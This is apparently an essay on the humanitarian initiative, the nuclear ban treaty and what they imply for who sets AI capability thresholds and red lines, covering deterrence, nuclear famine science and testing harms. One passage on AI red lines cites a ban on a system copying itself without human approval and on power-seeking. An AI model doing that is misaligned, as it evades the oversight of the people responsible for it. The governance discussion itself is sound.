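# The humanitarian initiative, the nuclear ban treaty and what they predict for AI red lines

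## Nuclear powers, states without the weapons, and AI thresholds

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW), or ban treaty, forbids its members to develop, test, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. States without nuclear weapons negotiated it in 2017, after a diplomatic effort called the humanitarian initiative that began in 2010. The initiative's supporters wanted governments to judge nuclear weapons by their effects on people and the environment rather than by their role in security policy. None of the nine states that possess nuclear weapons has joined.

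Artificial intelligence (AI) raises a related problem. Companies in a few countries (the developer states), chiefly the United States and China, build the most capable AI systems. Serious damage from one of these systems could also reach countries with no company at the frontier (non-developing states), and some of them want a part in deciding what AI developers may not do. The ban treaty came out of a similar earlier attempt, and its results are now several years old.

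### The bargain of 1968

The ban treaty's supporters built on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in July 1968 and has been in force since March 1970. Almost every state belongs to it. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. All four have nuclear weapons.

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, in the text provided by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state in Article IX as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states meet this definition: the United States, Russia as successor to the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France and China. India first tested a device in 1974, so it could join the treaty only by giving up its weapons.

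In Article II, all the other members promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons. Under Article III they accept safeguards, which are inspections and accounting by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to make sure nobody diverts civil nuclear material into bombs. In return, Article IV confirms their right to peaceful nuclear energy and to a share in the technology, and Article VI commits every party, including the five, to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race and on nuclear disarmament.

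Inspectors can check whether a state without nuclear weapons is keeping its side of this bargain, but nobody inspects whether the nuclear powers are negotiating disarmament in good faith. The only deadline in Article VI is that the arms race should cease "at an early date".

How much Article VI requires is disputed. On the narrowest reading, the parties must negotiate but need not reach a result. The International Court of Justice went further in a 1996 advisory opinion, holding unanimously that states must also bring the negotiations to a conclusion. *Overview of the Nuclear Disarmament Resource Collection*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security organisation in Washington, describes a legal obligation on the five nuclear powers to disarm fully, which is more than the article's wording supports. But the article places the duty on "each of the Parties", and states without the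 weapons have made use of this. The Arms Control Association's *The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons At A Glance* presents the ban treaty as a good-faith effort by its negotiators to carry out their own responsibility under the NPT.

They could not have done the same by amending the NPT. An amendment needs a majority of all parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party on the IAEA's Board of Governors at the time, so any one of the five can block a stricter Article VI. A separate treaty avoids this veto but binds only the states that join it. The NPT's preamble opens with the devastation that a nuclear war would bring upon "all mankind". The drafters of 1968 thus recognized that the danger was common to everyone, even though their treaty gave five states a lasting privilege over the response to it.

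### Deterrence, and the states that rely on it

Nuclear deterrence is the attempt to prevent an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. A state keeps weapons that would survive a first strike and lets its adversaries know that it might use them. When deterrence works, an adversary believes this, concludes that attacking would do it more harm than good, and holds back. Deterrence therefore depends on what the adversary believes. Norwegian People's Aid's *Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor 2026* (2026) describes deterrence as a psychological state that may or may not exist in an adversary's mind. The organisation supports the ban treaty, and Austria's foreign ministry funds the Monitor, but few defenders of deterrence would dispute that description, though they would add that the belief has held so far.

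Under extended deterrence, a nuclear-armed state threatens to use its weapons in defence of an ally, placing the ally under its "nuclear umbrella". This threat is harder to believe than one made in self-defence, because the protector would be risking its own cities for someone else's. Partly for that reason, allies take a visible part in the arrangement. Some join in nuclear planning and exercises, and Norwegian People's Aid counts six umbrella states that host another country's nuclear weapons: Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Türkiye host American weapons, and Belarus hosts Russian ones.

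The Monitor covers 197 states, made up of the 193 UN members and four others that can join the main weapons treaties. They fall into three classes. The last figure in the table is 197 minus the other two.

| Class | Number | Members | Position under the NPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-armed states | 9 | United States, Russia, China, France, United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, Israel, North Korea | The first five are its nuclear-weapon states; the other four are outside it |
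| Umbrella states | 33 | 32 allies of the United States, among them Germany, Norway, Japan and Australia; Belarus, an ally of Russia | Members without the right to nuclear weapons |
| Other non-possessor states | 155 | For example Austria, Mexico, South Africa, Kazakhstan | Almost all are members without the right to nuclear weapons |

Five countries have the legal status of "nuclear-weapon state," while "nuclear-armed state" refers to any of the nine that have the weapons. Umbrella states have no nuclear weapons of their own and would suffer in a nuclear war, quite possibly as targets, yet none has joined the ban treaty. The other 155 states without the weapons are divided. At the end of 2025, somewhat more than a third of them had neither signed the treaty nor become parties to it. A government's exposure to the harm is therefore not enough to predict which side it will take.

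### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

In practice each nuclear-armed state decides for itself how much nuclear risk to run, including how many warheads to keep, how ready they are and when it might fire them. No binding agreement has constrained the two largest arsenals since February 2026, when New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired, as the President of the UN General Assembly, Khalilur Rahman, pointed out in allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026). This conduct suggests that nuclear-armed states consider the judgement theirs to make, but the Arms Control Association lists different public objections to the ban treaty. These are that it distracts from other disarmament work and that it weakens the NPT by letting states choose between two sets of rules. States without the weapons answer that the harm would reach them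 too. In March 2025 the parties to the ban treaty declared that deterrence depends on a risk which "threatens the survival of all", as quoted by the Arms Control Association. According to MeteoWeb's *La riunione del TPNW respinge le armi* (2025), an Italian news report, the declaration counts every state among the threatened, whether it owns nuclear weapons, relies on them for protection or rejects them.

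States without nuclear weapons are asserting standing, which means a recognised claim to take part in deciding a matter. The term comes from the courts, where a person usually has to show some injury of their own before a judge will hear the case. These states base their claim on the harm they would suffer. Austria has led work to make this argument in terms of national security as well as compassion. *Security Risks Emanating from Nuclear Weapons* (2025), from VCDNP, a disarmament research centre in Vienna, describes a report on the security concerns of the ban treaty's parties that the Austrian ambassador Alexander Kmentt presented in March 2025. The security argument matters for standing because a state that cites its own security speaks as an injured party rather than a sympathetic bystander. But a state can assert standing for years without the nuclear powers recognising it, and even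 a state that has standing may be outvoted or ignored.

They want a part in deciding the catastrophic threshold, the level of harm or risk at which people hold a weapon, capability or activity to be unacceptable. The threshold can depend on how bad an event would be, how likely it is, or both. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, speaks of an "unacceptable level" of nuclear risk in Africanews' *South Africa says global tensions 'no reason' to slow down nuclear disarmament* (2026), but doesn't put a number on what would be acceptable. Melissa Parke, who directs the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, accepts no level of risk. She told the ban treaty's review conference that nobody can responsibly manage "a genocidal capability", allAfrica reports.

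The president of that conference, the South African ambassador Xolisa Mabhongo, said it "defies credibility" that states can keep nuclear weapons for ever and never use them, by design or by accident. His argument relies on risk accumulating over time. If the chance of nuclear use in any one year is *p*, and each year is independent of the others, the chance of at least one use in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* were 1 per cent, for illustration, the chance over fifty years would be about 40 per cent, and if *p* were 0.1 per cent, it would be about 5 per cent. Over a long enough period, both probabilities approach 100 per cent. But nobody knows *p*, and it surely changes from year to year. A defender of deterrence can also accept this calculation and still object that it leaves out the large conventional wars that might break out if the weapons were gone.

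Arguments about nuclear weapons often treat three questions as one: how bad the harm would be, where to draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable, and who has the right to draw it. Physicists, doctors and climate scientists can study the first. The second requires a value judgement about how much danger is worth bearing and for what benefit. The third is a question of politics and legitimacy that measurement can't settle.

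A state can recognise how severe the harm from nuclear weapons would be without supporting a ban. Norway's government hosted the first conference on the humanitarian impact of nuclear weapons, in 2013, so it almost certainly considered the subject grave. Yet Norway remains under the American nuclear umbrella and outside the ban treaty. The five nuclear-weapon states had also acknowledged the severity to some extent when they took part in the 2010 NPT review conference, which unanimously expressed concern at the "catastrophic humanitarian consequences" of nuclear use. They were still free to maintain that deterrence was the best protection against that harm, and the agreement gave other states no say in the decision.

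The main dates are these:

- **May 2010:** The NPT's members agree on the wording about catastrophic consequences.
- **March 2013 to December 2014:** Norway, Mexico and Austria each host a conference on the humanitarian impact of nuclear weapons.
- **7 July 2017:** Negotiators in New York adopt the ban treaty.
- **22 January 2021:** The ban treaty enters into force.
- **22 May 2026:** An NPT review conference ends without agreement for the third time running, after the failures of 2015 and 2022, as Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) relates.
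- **30 November 2026:** The ban treaty's first review conference opens in New York, with a programme running to 4 December.

### Capability thresholds and red lines for AI

One kind of limit in rules for advanced AI is the capability threshold, a level of ability at which a developer or regulator requires added safeguards or a halt. In a common example, if tests show that a model could give real help to an untrained person who wants to make a biological weapon, the company must strengthen its protections before release or hold the model back. The limit is conditional because the company may proceed if its safeguards are good enough.

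An AI red line is an outright prohibition on some use or behaviour of AI systems. The European Union's AI Act contains several, including a ban on public social scoring, the practice of rating people by their conduct or character. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the AI policy site of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, includes this ban among its examples. The essay, which does not necessarily reflect the OECD's views, distinguishes bans on what people do with a system from bans on what the system itself does. The social-scoring ban restricts users and deployers, while a rule that a model must refuse to help with biological weapons, whatever its user types, restricts the model's design. The same hazard can be subject to both a threshold for what a model is able to do and a red line for what it does.

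Developers mostly set the capability thresholds themselves, in safety frameworks that they write and can revise. Governments have done more to encourage this than to replace it. After the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, 20 technology organisations signed voluntary safety commitments, while 27 countries and the EU committed to identifying levels of risk that the most advanced systems must not cross without effective mitigation. Binding law has gone further on red lines than on thresholds, though it is patchy. Besides the European bans, the same essay cites legislation in Texas, New York and California, and Chinese rules that require providers of generative systems to show that their systems will not produce prohibited content.

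AI red lines are hard to define precisely, even for people who agree that they are necessary. A ban on a system copying itself without human approval covers an action that testers can observe, but a ban on "power-seeking" is much vaguer because a system may gather computing resources for an innocent task. The essay proposes that policymakers, regulators and experts draw the lines and that developers prove their systems stay within them. It calls for an international agreement but doesn't say how much influence a country with no AI developer of its own should have in that agreement.

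Despite the differences between a warhead and a computer program, the nuclear record is a precedent for two questions about AI. The first is whether states that would be harmed by a catastrophe, but do not control the technology that might cause it, can gain a say in deciding what is unacceptable. The second is whether the states that do control the technology change their behavior if the others draw the line without them.

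## Scientific studies of nuclear harm and the claim to a say

A state that claims a say over nuclear weapons has to show that their harm would reach it. Governments in Asia and Africa saw this early. NPT News Review's *The Security of All Peoples* (2026) recounts that delegates at the 1955 Bandung Conference called for a treaty banning nuclear weapons and proposed joint scientific work on how nuclear tests affect people and the environment. The humanitarian initiative returned to this approach in 2013. Its supporters pointed to the lack of adequate relief after a detonation, forecasts of famine far from the fighting, and the record of accidents and nuclear tests. The evidence is uneven, and some of the best-known numbers appeared only after the ban treaty existed.

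### Relief after a detonation

Norway's foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, chaired the Oslo conference of March 2013. He concluded from the experts' presentations that no state or international body was likely to cope adequately with the immediate emergency after a nuclear detonation, and that it might be impossible to build the capacity to do so even if governments tried. The governments present did not negotiate or vote on his summary.

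The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which aids victims of war, had reached much the same view earlier. *International assistance for victims of use of nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons* (2009), by ICRC staff members Robin Coupland and Dominique Loye, found no international plan or capacity adequate to help those victims. The main UN study came after the Oslo conference and tested its finding. *An Illusion of Safety* (August 2014), by John Borrie and Tim Caughley of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, concluded that UN relief agencies could offer little in the first hours and days, had hardly planned for a nuclear detonation, and would hesitate to send staff while another seemed possible.

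None of this depends on contested science. A nuclear attack on a city also damages its hospitals. International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW, 2026) told the ban treaty's review conference that the Hiroshima bomb destroyed 42 of the city's 45 hospitals, and that the Nagasaki bomb killed some 900 doctors, nurses, professors, students and patients at the university hospital. Survivors with severe burns need weeks of intensive care, and the United States has only about 2,000 specialised burn beds. Fallout also keeps rescuers away early on, when they could help most. Its dose rate takes about seven hours to fall to a tenth of its level one hour after the explosion, and about two days to fall to a hundredth.

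The same rapid decay gives critics an argument. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency's *Planning Guidance for Response to a Nuclear Detonation* (2022) advises people to go indoors at once and stay there, because a day or two of shelter could save a great many lives. IPPNW's claim that no health system could respond meaningfully to even one detonation is therefore too strong. A small weapon used against a ship or a remote base might not even cause mass casualties. But the more careful Oslo wording seems right for a detonation over a large city, and no later study has seriously challenged it.

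If nobody can repair the damage from a nuclear detonation, a state without nuclear weapons can protect its people only by influencing what happens beforehand. Neighbouring countries and relief agencies can also argue that they would be asked to help. But if the effects stayed inside one country, distant states might sympathise but would not be harmed themselves. To show that they would be harmed, the initiative needed evidence of effects that cross borders.

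### Soot, cooling and famine

Climate scientists have argued since the early 1980s that smoke from cities set on fire by nuclear explosions could cool the whole planet, an effect they call nuclear winter. Black soot in the smoke absorbs sunlight and heats the air around it, which makes the soot rise further. If it reaches the stratosphere, above the clouds, rain can't wash it out and it stays there for years. Less sunlight then reaches the ground, growing seasons shorten, rainfall drops and harvests fail.

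Two studies revived the subject in 2007. In *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts*, Alan Robock and colleagues modelled a war in which India and Pakistan explode 100 weapons the size of the Hiroshima bomb over cities. They assumed that this would put 5 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere, and in their climate model the Earth's surface cooled by about 1.25°C on average for several years. In *Nuclear winter revisited with a modern climate model and current nuclear arsenals*, Robock and two co-authors assumed 150 million tonnes of soot from a war between the United States and Russia. The modelled cooling was 7 to 8°C, which is more than the difference between the climate of the last century and the coldest part of the last ice age.

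Delegates at the humanitarian conferences knew about the effects of a smaller nuclear war mainly from Ira Helfand's *Nuclear famine* (2013), an IPPNW report which estimated that such a war could put two billion people at risk of famine. In 2022, five years after the ban treaty was adopted, Lili Xia, Robock and colleagues published the study that campaigners now cite most often, *Global food insecurity and famine from reduced crop, marine fishery and livestock production due to climate disruption from nuclear war soot injection*.

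Xia and colleagues ran six soot scenarios through a climate model and fed the resulting temperatures, rainfall and sunlight into models of crops and fisheries. They calculated how many calories each country would have in the second year after the war if international food trade had stopped, and how many people that food could keep alive at about 1,900 kilocalories a day. They assumed that everyone else would starve. Four of the six scenarios show the range of results.

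| War | Weapons and yield | Soot, million tonnes | Killed directly | Without food by the end of year two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India–Pakistan | 100 of 15 kilotons | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| India–Pakistan | 250 of 50 kilotons | 27 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| India–Pakistan | 250 of 100 kilotons | 37 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| United States–Russia | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

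In every row, famine kills many times more people than the explosions. The United States and Russia have fewer than 500 million inhabitants between them, so if their war starved 5.3 billion people, at least nine in ten of the dead would have lived elsewhere. The share of deaths abroad is less clear for an India–Pakistan war, because those two countries have well over a billion people themselves. Even so, these figures are the strongest evidence for other countries' claim to a say, because a Kenyan or Peruvian diplomat who accepts them can argue that nuclear war would kill Kenyans or Peruvians.

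Several assumptions push the figures up. The two-billion result assumes 100-kiloton warheads, which are larger than anything India or Pakistan is known to have tested successfully. The figures also assume that food trade would end, which is a guess about what exporting governments would do. Xia and colleagues counted some of the crops that normally feed animals as food for people, but a determined government might find other substitutes. For the smallest war, they estimate 255 million deaths from starvation, far below Helfand's two billion, though his figure counts people at risk rather than deaths.

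The main scientific dispute is about an earlier step, the amount of soot that reaches the stratosphere. In *Climate Impact of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2018), Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, simulated the fire itself instead of assuming how high its smoke would rise. They modeled the target on a district of Atlanta and found that most of the soot stayed low enough for rain to remove it fairly soon. They concluded that 100 small weapons were very unlikely to cool the planet significantly.

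Robock, Brian Toon and Charles Bardeen replied in a comment published in 2019. They objected that the simulated district contained much less fuel than a dense South Asian city, that its winds were too strong for a firestorm to form, and that the simulation ended after 40 minutes. Reisner's group ran further simulations with more fuel and did not change its conclusion.

Benjamin Wagman and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore, the other main American weapons-design laboratory, reached a conclusion between the two in *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020). In their simulations, smoke reached the stratosphere and cooled the climate for years if the city held a lot of combustible material per square metre, but stayed low and washed out if it held little. Nathaniel Tarshish and David Romps then found a physical reason why simulations of dry air might put the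 smoke too low. In *Latent Heating Is Required for Firestorm Plumes to Reach the Stratosphere* (2022), they calculated that the fire's heat alone cannot lift smoke that high, and that much of the lift comes from water vapour condensing in the plume.

Real fires don't settle whether the nuclear-winter models are right. Smoke from the burning Kuwaiti oil wells of 1991 stayed low and did not cause the widespread cooling that some scientists had feared. Smoke from forest fires in British Columbia in 2017 did rise on its own, by about ten kilometres over two months, as the models predict, but there was far less of it than the models assume for a nuclear war.

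More recent reviews mostly record how much remains unknown. The US National Academies examined the whole causal chain in *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), found important gaps at many steps, and recommended that different groups run their models on the same scenarios. Toon, a co-author of Xia's who has worked on nuclear winter since the 1980s, also acknowledges the uncertainty. CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), the announcement of a lecture he was to give at Stanford in October 2026, lists the uncertain steps as targets, fuel, ignition, smoke production, lofting, rainout, and the responses of climate and crops. According to the announcement, blast deaths are fairly easy to calculate, while deaths from environmental change are "difficult to predict" and could be ten times as many.

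Other assessments depend less on soot. NTI's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* argues that the world's food, water, energy and financial systems are so closely linked that even a "limited" exchange could set off failures far from any explosion. Participants in the *Stockholm workshop on Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026), convened by Pugwash, an international network of scientists concerned with weapons, also expected broken supply chains to disrupt food, medicine and energy for years.

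*Nuclear war and malicious use of AI could end humanity by 2100* (Benton, 2026) reports that a commission of 37 experts for the medical journal *The Lancet* ranked 17 threats to health between now and 2100, and placed nuclear war, including the famine after it, at the top alongside malicious use of AI. The experts measured the threats in disability-adjusted life years, the sum of years lost to early death and years lived with illness or injury, weighted by severity. Any such ranking must assume either a probability of nuclear war or a worst case, so nuclear war's place at the top isn't independent evidence of the danger.

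Taken together, the studies make it quite plausible that a large war between the United States and Russia would cause a global famine, but the climate effects of a small regional war remain an open question. Campaigners usually claim more than this, though the evidence is still well beyond what a state would need to show that it has something at stake.

### False alarms and accidents

Evidence of how severe a nuclear war would be doesn't show how likely one is, so the initiative's supporters turned to near-accidents. Patricia Lewis and colleagues at Chatham House, a research institute in London, collected 13 cases from 1962 to 2002 in *Too Close for Comfort* (2014). In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that a real attack would begin with more than five and reported a false alarm. In January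 1995, Russian radar operators took a Norwegian research rocket for a possible missile, although Norway had announced the launch in advance, and the warning reached President Yeltsin.

Such cases matter for standing because a country outside the conflict cannot prevent a false alarm between two other states, whether by deterrence or appeasement.

It is much harder to say how close these events came to war, because governments release few of the records and historians disagree about those they have. Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), disputes the common view that a NATO exercise in November 1983, Able Archer, nearly led the Soviet Union to attack. A defender of deterrence can also argue that the safeguards worked, because every alarm ended without a launch. The Petrov case weakens that argument, since the safeguard was one officer's hunch.

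The TPNW Scientific Advisory Group's *Update to the 2023 report of the Scientific Advisory Group* (2025) repeats the Group's earlier judgement that the available data cannot support a meaningful estimate of the risk of nuclear use in an actual conflict. It mentions reports that American intelligence put the chance of Russian use in Ukraine at 50 per cent or higher in late 2022. Press accounts attached that figure to one scenario, a collapse of the Russian lines, so it is not a general estimate. The Group also warns that an adversary may misread nuclear exercises during a crisis, and suggests advance notice of exercises and a moratorium on them at such times. For this warning it cites the Chatham House study, whose lead author now co-chairs the Group, so the two sources are not independent.

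### Harm from nuclear testing

Nuclear testing has already harmed people. América TeVé's *ONU destaca negativa de potencias nucleares a ratificar prohibición de ensayos*, an Associated Press report, counts more than 2,000 test explosions since 1945, fewer than a dozen of them in the past three decades. The Soviet Union carried out about 456 tests near Semey in what is now Kazakhstan, and the United States, Britain and France carried out 318 across the Pacific, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). The United States also exploded 928 devices on its own mainland. Tina Cordova, from New Mexico, told the UN General Assembly that nobody warned her family before or after the first test in 1945, and that every generation since has had cancer.

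The total number of deaths is uncertain. IPPNW estimates around one million excess cancer deaths worldwide. Such estimates generally multiply very small radiation doses by very large populations, assuming that cancer risk stays proportional to dose even at the lowest doses. Regulators use the same assumption to set safety limits, but nobody can identify most of these deaths individually, and the true total could be much lower or somewhat higher.

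Some test sites have been studied much more thoroughly than others. Kazakh scientists have mapped contamination at the Semipalatinsk test site, and the TPNW Scientific Advisory Group reports that about 8,400 square kilometres of the country need remediation under Kazakh law. Kiribati, a Pacific state where Britain and the United States exploded 33 devices, has no comparable record. Nobody has comprehensively studied the long-term effects on its people's health, and the last environmental survey of the test islands is more than 20 years old. Britain maintains that any necessary clean-up is complete, but according to the Group it has released no significant primary measurements. Kiribati therefore cannot prove the full extent of the harm without data that Britain holds.

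Kazakhstan and Kiribati have joined the ban treaty and lead its work on helping victims. The Marshall Islands, where American tests displaced whole communities, have about as strong a claim to injury as any country, but they have not ratified the treaty. According to FAS, their ambassador complained to the treaty's members in 2025 that the text leaves affected countries to pay for damage they did not choose.

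The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 is an encouraging precedent. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, scientists measured radioactive strontium from nuclear tests in milk and children's teeth, and public alarm over fallout helped bring about the treaty. But the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain negotiated it among themselves and gave up little of military value, since they could go on testing underground.

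### The treaty's Scientific Advisory Group

The members of the ban treaty wanted expertise independent of the nuclear powers, and in 2022 they set up the Scientific Advisory Group. Member governments nominate its 15 experts, who serve in a personal capacity. Its co-chairs, Lewis and Mian (2025), write in *The Scientific Advisory Group* that no earlier nuclear weapons treaty had such a body. A Princeton team that included Mian had proposed it in 2019. The Group mostly gathers and assesses other people's research, and its members share the treaty's aims, so its papers are most useful where they quote sources that do not share those aims.

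One of two good examples in the 2025 paper is a US National Intelligence Council memorandum, written in November 2022 and declassified in 2024, on how Russian use of nuclear weapons in Ukraine would affect the world economy. The Council expected higher food prices, strong pressure on oil and gas prices, recession in many countries and default in some emerging economies. It had low confidence in any forecast of how long or how severe the disruption would be, because there was no precedent. But the analysis is the American government's own, and it covers the use of even a single weapon. The harm it describes doesn't depend on soot, so a poor food-importing country could base a claim to standing on it even if Los Alamos is right about the smoke.

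The other is *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism*, a review that Congress commissioned from the National Academies. The reviewers, who had access to classified briefings up to the Secret level, found that the US military's models of a nuclear strike cover blast, cratering, ground shock and some civilian casualties, but leave out political, economic and social effects. They also found that no government rule requires planners to include those effects. They called this modelling "partial", and a planner who relies on it gives no weight to a famine or a debt crisis in a country far from the war. This may be the paper's most useful finding for states that want a say, since they can argue that the people who decide are not counting their losses.

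The Group recommends that treaty members learn to model these effects themselves and check one another's work. *Key Findings and Recommendations from the TPNW Scientific Advisory Group* (Mian and Kütt, 2025) adds that independent research on the modernisation of nuclear arsenals is relatively scarce. The Group has since begun to build a wider network of scientists, with 24 members in its pilot phase. The Group's next public report was due at the treaty's first review conference, where IPPNW asked governments to renew the Group's mandate.

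The scientific case also comes from outside the campaign for a ban. In 2024 the science academies of the G7 countries, all nuclear powers or umbrella states, jointly warned that full-scale nuclear war would cause harm worldwide and could, in the worst cases, lead to a mass extinction. They asked their leaders to reaffirm the goal of a world without nuclear weapons, but did not ask them to join the treaty.

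### The UN panel and the votes against it

In 2023 the Scientific Advisory Group recommended a new UN study of nuclear war, because the last one dated from the 1980s. Ireland and New Zealand proposed it to the General Assembly, which created an independent Scientific Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War on 24 December 2024. FAS counts 136 votes in favour, 29 abstentions and 3 votes against, from France, Russia and the United Kingdom. UNA-UK, a British pro-UN association, reports 144 in favour, which is probably the tally from the committee stage some weeks earlier. It also reports that China and eight NATO members supported the study. Norway was among the sponsors.

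*New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war*, by the disarmament campaign group Reaching Critical Will, says the governments that opposed the study know how devastating their weapons are and fear the public finding out. After the 2026 NPT review conference, the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) similarly accused the nuclear-armed states and their allies of resisting references to established scientific findings, according to Platform Times' *Review conference ends without agreement as disarmament push stalls*. A less sinister explanation for the votes is that the governments expected campaigners to use the study against them. Reaching Critical Will itself calls the study a useful tool for building support. The nuclear powers did not vote as a bloc, since China voted for the study and the United States did not vote against it.

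According to UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, the panel's mandate is to examine the physical and social effects of nuclear war locally, regionally and globally, over periods from days to decades. It has to cover climate, radiation, public health, farming, ecosystems and the world economy, and to take evidence from affected communities. The Secretary-General appointed its 21 members in July 2025 from seven fields, ranging from nuclear physics to applied economics. The Mexican physicist Ana María Cetto chairs it. New India Abroad's *Indian-origin scientist joins UN panel to assess nuclear war impact* reports that one member, Manvendra Dubey, is from Los Alamos. That should help the panel's credibility, because modellers there are the best-known critics of the famine studies.

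A remark by Masao Tomonaga, one of the two deputy chairs, may have the opposite effect. Tomonaga is a doctor from Nagasaki who survived the atomic bombing. The Nation's *UN Nuclear war panel launched with Hibakusha as deputy chair* (2025) quotes him at the first meeting, in September 2025, as hoping to show that nuclear war "would annihilate the human race" and calling for a break with deterrence. His experience gives him every right to that opinion, but the panel had only just begun its work, and human extinction goes beyond what even Xia and colleagues estimate.

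The panel consulted governments, scientists and campaigners in New York on 30 April 2026, according to Human Rights Now's *Report on the Side Event at the 2026 NPT Review Conference II* (2026). It is due to report to the General Assembly in 2027. If it resolves any part of the soot dispute, it will be the first body to do so.

### Whose deaths count

Whether a risk seems acceptable depends on whose losses are counted, as a simple calculation with hypothetical figures shows. Suppose that a nuclear war would kill 2 billion people. Suppose also that without nuclear deterrence there would be a 1 per cent chance each year of a large conventional war that kills 50 million, and that deterrence removes this chance entirely.

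Deterrence then saves an average of 500,000 lives a year, which is 1 per cent of 50 million. Nuclear war kills an average of *p* × 2 billion people a year, where *p* is the yearly chance of nuclear war that comes with keeping the weapons. The two numbers are equal when *p* is 500,000 divided by 2 billion, or 0.025 per cent. Deterrence saves more lives than it takes, on average, only if *p* is below that.

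Suppose countries outside the fighting would suffer 90 per cent of the deaths in the nuclear war, mostly from famine, but only 10 per cent of the deaths in the conventional war.

| Whose deaths count | Nuclear war | Conventional war | Break-even yearly chance of nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | 2 billion | 50 million | 0.025% |
| Countries outside the fighting | 1.8 billion | 5 million | about 0.003% |
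| Countries in the fighting | 200 million | 45 million | about 0.23% |

The countries in the fighting could rationally accept a risk about 80 times as high as the other countries could. The two groups agree on every fact and count lives in the same way, and differ only in whose lives they count.

The soot dispute affects this gap. If the soot stays low and there is no famine, nuclear war might kill 100 million people, perhaps 10 per cent of them outside the fighting. The break-even chance is then 0.5 per cent both for everyone and for the outsiders alone, because the outsiders suffer the same share of the deaths in both kinds of war. They would still have an interest in preventing nuclear war, but on these figures they would have no reason to set a stricter limit than the nuclear powers. The case for a separate voice therefore depends heavily on effects that cross borders, through the climate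 or the economy.

The absence of nuclear war since 1945 cannot show whether the yearly risk is above or below these break-even points. If the yearly chance had been constant and each year independent, 81 years without a nuclear war would rule out only a chance above about 3.6 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. All the break-even points above are far lower.

### The case for deterrence

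A defender of deterrence can accept every finding about harm and draw the opposite conclusion. In this view, deterrence works because nuclear war would be terrible, so proof that it would be worse than governments thought should make them more careful. If the famine models are right, a country that launched a large attack would risk starving its own people even if nobody fired back.

The defender would also say that the example above undervalues peace. The Second World War killed at least 60 million people, and since 1945 the great powers have not fought one another directly on a similar scale. The dead included people who were not citizens of the great powers, such as the roughly three million who died in the Bengal famine of 1943, in a colony whose people had no say in whether they were at war. If deterrence prevents a 3 per cent yearly chance of a war that kills 100 million, and 30 per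 cent of the dead would live outside the fighting, the outsiders' break-even point rises from about 0.003 to 0.05 per cent, some 18 times higher.

Abolition would carry its own nuclear risks. Thomas Schelling, an economist who helped develop the theory of deterrence, argued in *A World Without Nuclear Weapons?* (2009) that countries would still know how to build the bomb. In a serious crisis they would race to rearm, and the first to finish would be tempted to strike. The risk of nuclear war might therefore be no smaller in a disarmed world than in an armed one. On this view, false alarms are a reason for better warning systems and more time to decide, and governments can have both without giving up the weapons.

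These are serious arguments, but they depend most on their weakest claim, that deterrence has prevented wars. Nobody knows how many it has prevented. The long peace among the great powers also coincided with American alliances, growing trade and memories of 1945, and there is no world without nuclear weapons to compare it with. The argument from severity assumes that leaders have accurate information and time to think, but in the accidents on record they had little of either. The argument is also hard to reconcile with the planning models that leave out famine, because planners can hardly be restrained by an effect they do not count.

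South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, told reporters at the review conference that instability makes eliminating nuclear weapons more urgent, Africanews reported. He recalled that his country had built nuclear weapons and then destroyed them. Lamola and the defenders of deterrence agree that the world has become more dangerous. They disagree about whether nuclear weapons are the main source of the danger or the main protection against it, and more research on soot would not change either view.

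### From a hearing to a threshold

Science can support a government's claim to be heard because the government only has to show a credible chance that a decision others make will seriously harm its people. It does not have to prove the worst case or know the probability of war. The American intelligence memorandum is probably enough to show this, and the famine studies make the case much stronger. Kazakhstan and Kiribati can also point to land that is already contaminated.

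To set the threshold itself, governments would also need to know the yearly chance of nuclear war, which the treaty's own advisers say nobody can estimate, and the number of wars that deterrence prevents, which may be unknowable. Even with both figures, they would have to decide whether a government may put its own citizens first, and whether a catastrophe from which civilisation might not recover deserves more weight than its expected death toll alone would give it.

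Evidence of harm also does not settle how much of a say those harmed should get. They could be given a chance to speak, a vote or a veto, and a nuclear power can let them speak without changing what it does. People in Germany and Japan would also starve in Xia's largest scenario, yet both governments still reject a ban, so the ban's supporters had to win votes as well as scientific arguments.

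## From the conferences to the treaty text

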